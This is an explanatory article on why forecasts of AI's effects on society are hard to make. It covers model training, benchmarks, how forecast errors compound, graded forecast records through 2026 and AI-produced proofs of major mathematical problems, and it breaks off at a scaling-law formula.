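# Why AI's effects on society are hard to forecast, and whether language-model progress will continue

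## What a forecast of AI's effects has to get right

Forecasts of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society are predictions about how AI systems will change work, politics and daily life by a stated date, often about a year away. Most now rest on a guess about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a January 2026 column for MIT Technology Review, "Why AI predictions are so hard", the journalist James O'Donnell attributed the difficulty to three unanswered questions: whether language models will keep getting smarter, whether the industry can win over a hostile public, and what lawmakers will do.

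A forecast of AI's effects has to account for model progress, adoption and politics. Model progress depends on engineering and money, but politics affects it too, since a law that delays data centres can slow the next model. A much better model, in turn, gives people more to object to and legislators more to regulate. Before it angers voters, people have to find it useful at work, employers have to pay for it, and jobs or services have to change as a result.

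### How language models work and improve

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The model gains its knowledge through training rather than from people writing it in by hand. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

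Pretraining is the first stage of this process. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data that includes chemistry textbooks and court judgments, so predicting well requires learning a fair amount about chemistry and law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Developers track this stage by pretraining loss, the pretrained model's average error when it predicts text it hasn't seen. This measure bears directly on O'Donnell's question about smarter models, because OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from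 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026).

Later, reinforcement learning rewards the model for successful outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes the reward is based on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often mark the output by comparing it with a known answer or running the code against tests. Automatic marking takes little human effort, so developers can do a lot of it. Forecasters therefore have reason to be careful about assuming that progress in one field will carry over to another. A model may improve quickly at programming because programs are easy to check, but it's much less clear what that implies for negotiating a lease. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about how far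 such gains would spread beyond mathematics and code.

A model's performance also depends on how much computing power it uses when it runs. Developers have trained reasoning models to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and confidently justified every line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. A model therefore has no single level of ability, because the same weights can go from a poor result to a good one when given more computing power.

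An agent is an AI system that can plan and act towards a goal using tools. For example, an agent can open an airline's site and book a flight rather than just suggest one, as a chatbot would. Developers build agents by surrounding a model with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it things like a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names scaffolding as one of four drivers of progress, along with pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power at the time of use, and finds that all four have kept working so far.

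### Benchmarks and probability forecasts

Researchers usually measure models' improvement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and around 95% by the spring of 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Forecasters like benchmarks because they yield dated numbers that one can plot and extend.

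Benchmarks have known faults. Once models score 95%, a better model has little room to score higher, which researchers call saturation. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may be recalling an answer rather than working it out. High scores can also overstate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software.

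A probability forecast assigns a probability to a claim that will turn out true or false. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance to the claim "At least 40% of firms in this country will report using AI agents in next December's official survey." "AI will transform the office" is too vague to forecast this way, because people couldn't agree on whether it had happened. A single outcome can't show that 30% was the wrong number, but many forecasts can be checked together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the claims given a 30% chance come true, and the same holds for other probabilities.

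Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a person can achieve it by quoting long-run averages. The Brier score is a common way to reward sharper forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. For quantities such as revenue or employment, forecasters usually give a middle estimate and a range instead. An 80% range should contain the true value four times in five.

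Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which participants estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI developers would make as much progress in two years as they had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, gave 8%.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) distinguishes two ways to forecast AI capabilities. One is to extrapolate from what AI could do in the past and how fast that changed. The other is to reason from first principles about how hard a task is, considering what resources the human brain uses, how much training data exists in the field, and how difficult it is to get a reward signal. Extrapolation needs a measure that will still be informative next year. First-principles reasoning can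 cover tasks on which no model has yet made progress, but it is bad at predicting when AI will be able to do them.

### From resources to effects

A forecast about society has to cover six steps in order: resources, model quality, test performance, usefulness at work, adoption, and effects together with the reaction to them. Suppose someone wants to know how much clerical work AI will take over in a large country within a year.

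A forecast of AI's effects starts with resources, meaning chips, electricity, data, researchers and the money to pay for them. Some of these can be predicted because companies announce data centres before they build them. It is harder to predict how much the resources will improve models. That depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues estimate only that it has grown by a factor of between two and six a year. Even if researchers are right about the overall trend, they can't reliably say when a particular ability will appear.

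Next the forecaster needs to know how well the new models will do on tests that resemble clerical tasks, and whether good results mean the models will be useful in an office. A model can do well on such tests and still be less useful at work. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The clerical equivalent would be a letter that reads well but quotes the wrong policy number. If a clerk must check every letter, much of the saving is lost.

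A forecast of AI's effects has to account for how quickly organizations adopt it. The United Nations panel separates access to AI, which a company can buy, from adoption, which requires it to train staff, organize its data and change how work gets done. High upfront costs and resistance to change hold some firms back. The speed of adoption varies widely between sectors. Programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, while Bengio and colleagues note that healthcare AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A year-ahead forecast about hospitals may therefore depend much more on models that are already several years old than on next year's models.

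Knowing that AI will be widely adopted is not enough to predict its effects. An insurer that saves a thousand clerical hours can cut staff, answer letters faster or take on more customers. The United Nations panel contrasts the United States, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to others, with Denmark, where measured effects are near zero. A forecast must then predict how people will react to the effects, which is the subject of O'Donnell's questions about the public and lawmakers. There is some reason to think these later steps are the hardest to forecast. Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier long-range forecast, held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

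### How the errors add up

The trouble with a sequence like this is that uncertainty at each step multiplies. The clerical example shows how much, with invented numbers. Let the forecaster's middle estimates for a year from now be as follows:

- Clerks spend 100 million hours a week on tasks that a model could do.
- Employers who have adopted AI account for 25% of those hours.
- Their staff hand 40% of the hours in question over to it.
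- After checking and correction, 40% of the hours handed over are a real saving.

The product is 4 million hours a week, or the work of 100,000 people at 40 hours each. Suppose the forecaster knows each of the four quantities only to within a factor of 2 either way, so that the 25% could be anything from 12.5% to 50%. That much doubt is fairly ordinary in this field. For example, the United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. In a year, that length would multiply by about 3.3 at the slower rate and by 8 at the faster one.

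The uncertainty in the product depends on whether the errors in the four quantities are independent. Each quantity may be off by one doubling, a factor of 2, and errors counted in doublings add when the quantities are multiplied. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their total is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), which is two doublings, or a factor of 4. If the errors all move together, they add up to four doublings, or a factor of 16.

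When the errors are partly correlated, the combined uncertainty depends on their correlation, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move together perfectly. For four errors of one doubling each, with the same correlation r between every pair, the combined uncertainty in doublings is the square root of 4 + 12r.

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty either way | Range around 100,000 workers |
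|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 4 | 25,000 to 400,000 |
| 0.25 | factor of about 6 | 16,000 to 630,000 |
| 0.5 | factor of about 9 | 11,000 to 900,000 |
| 1 | factor of 16 | 6,000 to 1.6 million |

These ranges have equal confidence, assuming the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve. If each original range was an 80% range, the true figure has about a one in 200 chance of exceeding 1.6 million when the errors are independent, and a one in ten chance when they move together.

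AI forecasts probably lie nearer to the factor of 16, for several reasons. The most obvious is that an improvement in model quality raises all four numbers in the example. If next year's models are better than expected, they can do more clerical tasks, more employers will want them, staff will trust them with more, and less of the output will need correction.

Adoption also affects the resources available for AI development, because companies need revenue to keep investing. Bengio and colleagues warn that if current investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may sharply cut spending on scaling, the growth in computing power and data behind much of the recent progress. Slow uptake this year could therefore lead to weaker models later, which would slow uptake further. This feedback matters less for a twelve-month forecast than for longer ones because it has less time to take effect.

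A forecast also has to account for the research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The United Nations panel notes that access to frontier models is increasingly important for producing the next generation. In the pilot study, superforecasters initially put the chance of six years' progress in two years at 8%. The estimate rose to 18% when forecasters supposed that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. A forecast that misjudged this ability would also misjudge the pace of later progress.

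Assuming that the errors in a forecast are perfectly correlated is too pessimistic. A bigger jump in capability may provoke stronger opposition and stricter laws, so that an underestimate at one end of the sequence partly offsets an overestimate at the other. Some steps also depend little on capability. A hospital's approval process, for example, takes about the same time however good the model is. The case for a high correlation also rests on reasoning about causes rather than on measurement. But a correlation of only about 0.4 is enough to bring the combined error to a factor of 8, which in multiplicative terms is halfway between the factor of 4 for independent errors and the factor of 16 for perfectly correlated ones.

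Correlated errors do have one advantage: learning one of the four quantities also improves the estimates of the other three. If the errors are independent and the forecaster learns one quantity exactly, the uncertainty in the product falls from a factor of 4 to about 3.3. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from a factor of about 9 to about 3.8.

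## How year-ahead forecasts have fared

Large crowds of forecasters do fairly well on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms, which found that the forecasts were generally well calibrated. But in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low, and AI seems to be one of those areas. Forecasters have mostly underestimated the technology, although they have been about right on a fair number of questions and have overestimated it on others.

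### A tournament from 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes known so far, which cover 38 of the 172 questions. Some of these forecasts looked about three years ahead rather than one, but few other AI forecasts from that time give both a probability and a checkable outcome.

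Both groups expected too little of AI. The table gives the probability that each group put on what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
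| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% therefore has a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.835, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no system had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. Lowering a forecast from 8.6% to 2.3% improves the score by about 0.007 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by about 0.119 if it does. The lower forecast gives a better average score only if such events fail to happen more than 17 times for each time they happen.

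One miss proves little, since about one in 43 events forecast at 2.3% should happen, but four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence against the forecasts. The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raise all of these scores at once. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. Even if the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the chance of all four would have been no higher than that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

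The same people made the opposite error about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So a general reluctance to make bold predictions about technology can't explain the results on AI.

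Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not demonstrably more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which made it easier for the simple rules to be accurate.

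### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest comes closer to a proper test of year-ahead forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually bullish. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

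| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
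| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rises to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Its persuasion rating rises to high | Medium | 40% likely | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Its model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
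| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI originally counted the OSWorld forecast as close too, based on an outcome of 66.3%, but a later correction showed it was nearly 13 points too low. On Cybench, some respondents thought companies wouldn't publish high scores because such scores might look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Others judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the trend.

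The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look somewhat better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 respondents answered after the announcement, so most were forecasting a rise from 24% to 40%, which is much easier than forecasting a twentyfold rise from 2%.

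Three of the questions about risk ratings had a clear outcome, and in each case the rating rose. The median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, averaging 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The worst score, 0.49, was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But giving meaningful help to people with only basic training was also enough for a high rating, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done that.

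Revenue was almost double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the corrected starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the error. Revenue in fact grew by a factor of about 4.8, so underestimated growth accounts for another factor of about 1.4.

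Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion, even though she was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark.

The forecast for public concern, by contrast, was too high, at about three times the outcome. Some respondents who answered above 5% had expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems. The percentages are small, however, and Epoch AI suspects many respondents just picked a round figure such as 1% or 2%.

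The group was roughly right about benchmark scores, but of its forecasts for revenue and public concern, one was far too low and the other far too high. If model quality drove everything else, those two forecasts should have been roughly right as well. This is a reason to doubt that errors at different steps between resources and effects are close to perfectly correlated, though two questions in a single year can't settle it.

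Respondents' long-run views made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

### Scenarios, company leaders and yearly lists

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%. A development that the scenario puts 12 months away would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

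The errors behind this average ran in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion about four months earlier than it did. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The gap was wider a year later. The scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts available, even though it was meant to be aggressive.

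Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, so it matters how much the grade depends on their choices. The grade is about 65% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

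Company leaders were too optimistic about 2025. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small collection of prominent predictions, counts all three as misses. A larger collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, also found mostly overestimates. It explains that such a collection would lean that way because people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

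Todd argues that the leaders were wrong more about timing than about what would happen. In his view, someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that rule, Amodei's prediction would have been due between September 2025 and September 2026. The rule is a useful correction, but it is generous for a year-ahead forecast, because allowing up to three times as long turns "next year" into "some time in the next three years". It also doesn't help with a claim as vague as Musk's, since people would disagree about when it had come true.

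The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has a longer record. Its authors make about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grade them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The predictions carry no probabilities, so they have no Brier score. Many concern unlikely events, which makes the 48% hit rate better than it sounds.

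The failed predictions were often wrong about timing. For example, one from 2023 said that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened later than predicted. With half credit for partly right answers, the predictions scored highest on products, adoption and company behaviour, at 75%, and lowest on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. Those last two fields had only four predictions each.

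This record also offers at most suggestive evidence that year-ahead forecasts have become less reliable. The authors scored 31 of 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 as hits, but only two of ten from 2025. At the earlier hit rate, ten predictions would produce two or fewer hits about 4% of the time. But five of the ten were partly right, and if such predictions get half credit in both periods, the score falls only from 59% to 45%.

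### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that collects forecasts and the reasons for them from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. A larger panel can average out some of the disagreement, but it doesn't remove each member's uncertainty.

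In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the panel forecast AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the longest software task it would be able to complete with 80% success. Researchers measure task length by the time a human expert would need, and the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

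The experts' number looks like what one would get by extending an old trend. If task length doubles every seven months, the slower of the two rates the United Nations panel cites, 1.5 hours in late April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours. Todd had forecast six hours, and that forecast still seemed on track in October.

Other forecasts for 2026 also proved too low before the year ended. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most participants did. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

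One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented those shares as probabilities. But a panellist who is barely confident that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who is certain of it. The institute corrected its wording after critics objected, including one writing as titotal. Its *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

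Critics also thought the slow scenario wasn't slow. It included AI that could handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and panellists had no lower option. A member of the research team replied that "best match" also covers slower progress. That is a fair reading of the wording, but labelling such a scenario slow may still raise people's idea of normal progress.

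Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a broader test because they include everyday tasks. In January, Cotra estimated about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the status of these forecasts as of August 13.

| Field | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
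|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
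| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December. About four were already done by the middle of August. Planned Obsolescence puts the pace at 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected, which is a moderate error overall. The error was large in mathematics, where progress was well ahead of the forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

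### The mathematics surprise

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one before 2026. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

Later forecasts were less extreme but still cautious. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve one alone and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal, but only 17 people had made forecasts.

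There were exceptions. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025, and was wrong by about nine months.

At the start of 2026, it was still reasonable to doubt that AI could do research mathematics at all. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, discussed whether there was convincing evidence that AI was speeding up mathematical research. In January, Cotra estimated only about a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish that year.

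In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. A June article in The Washington Post (2026) still described choosing fruitful questions as something AI hadn't mastered. In July several AI systems earned perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad. By August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified the results. Cotra then considered the January forecast beaten "in spirit", although several people doubted that an agent could explain such a result well enough to write the paper.

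Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters said in the summer that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026. That is close to the historical rate, since people had solved one in 26 years, or roughly 4% a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that one solved problem was little evidence to base a forecast on. The superforecaster replied that the question hadn't felt harder to forecast than others.

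On September 1, after rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI started an unreleased model on all six remaining problems. The effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and lasted about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company.

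AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and spins faster as its core shrinks, until the solution develops a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth. Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, verified the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof that AI had yet found.

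A forecast of 5% for that event has a Brier score of 0.90. The forecasters have an excuse, since nobody could have tested the model in early summer, before its training began in late August. Brown's remark suggests that even access to the model wouldn't have helped much.

The result doesn't look like a lucky accident either. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI tools on closely related problems for nearly a year. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from their sessions with the company's coding tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work before it was released, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models. Whether or not the data helped, more than one group was getting close to the result.

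Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. The same day, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day. The median answer from December 2024 was wrong by about 28 years.

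This won't necessarily hold in every field. A computer can't check a wedding plan the way it can check a proof, and in August AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

### Why the forecasts missed

Several of the underestimates started from outdated numbers. The revenue forecast for 2025 used a figure that was four months out of date, and the FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% about a week after Cotra registered a forecast. The panel's time-horizon figure was surpassed before the survey closed. When a quantity doubles every few months, a baseline that is three months old can cause a larger error than a poor guess about growth.

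Forecasters also gave too much weight to older, slower trends. Todd explains that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the two rates. Progress continued at the faster rate. The choice was defensible at the time, since fast growth often slows down. The 2022 tournament shows that extending the current trend is hard to beat, but forecasters still have to decide how many years of data to use when estimating that trend.

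Forecasters also misjudged how benchmark percentages would rise. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise as only two points will expect far too little later. But scores can't keep doubling near the top of the scale. Some forecasters expected the steep part of the curve to carry SWE-Bench Verified scores almost to 90%, and their forecasts were too high.

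Forecasters had much less data to extrapolate from when predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why the AI Digest respondents did worse on real-world questions than on benchmarks. A benchmark may have dozens of dated scores, but someone forecasting public concern about AI may have only a few polls in which almost nobody mentioned it.

Forecasters overestimated public concern, company valuations and the role of agents in the workforce, which all depended on decisions by large numbers of people or organisations. Revenue did too, but forecasters underestimated it, so such dependence doesn't always lead to overestimates. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and so far they have been right about these broad effects.

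### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. In 2024, the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability, behind superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd as language models moved ahead, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since, which it acknowledges is a weakness of the comparison.

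Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* cites an earlier test in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had access to. A system could score well by copying the market, without any judgment of its own. This objection is strongest for questions drawn from prediction markets. Many of the benchmark's other questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May.

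Metaculus has more direct evidence, because it compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also depends heavily on which bots are included, because a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points.

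In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they couldn't. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament.

It's doubtful that this skill carries over to questions about AI. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly", where both the best people and the best AI systems have underestimated progress year after year. Both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. This is roughly what one should expect if the systems rely on past frequencies, published data and other people's opinions, which have all tended to lag behind AI progress. A system that learns from human forecasts, or reads them before it answers, will tend to repeat their errors.

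Forecasts of social effects often require conditional reasoning, such as estimating how a new law would change the number of data centres. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

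Surveying a panel of experts takes weeks, and in April 2026 one of the panel's questions went out of date during the survey. An AI system can produce a new forecast every morning from the latest figures. This should reduce errors from old baselines, though the forecast still depends on which trend the system extends.

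## Where language-model progress comes from, and what happens when one source stalls

Extrapolating a trend works only while its causes continue. Language-model progress comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power used when the model runs, and better algorithms, which don't all speed up or slow down at the same time. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years while its models became far more capable, and then pretraining improved very quickly in 2026.

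### Pretraining and its scaling law

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more text. Researchers describe the pattern with a formula known as a scaling law. The standard version is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

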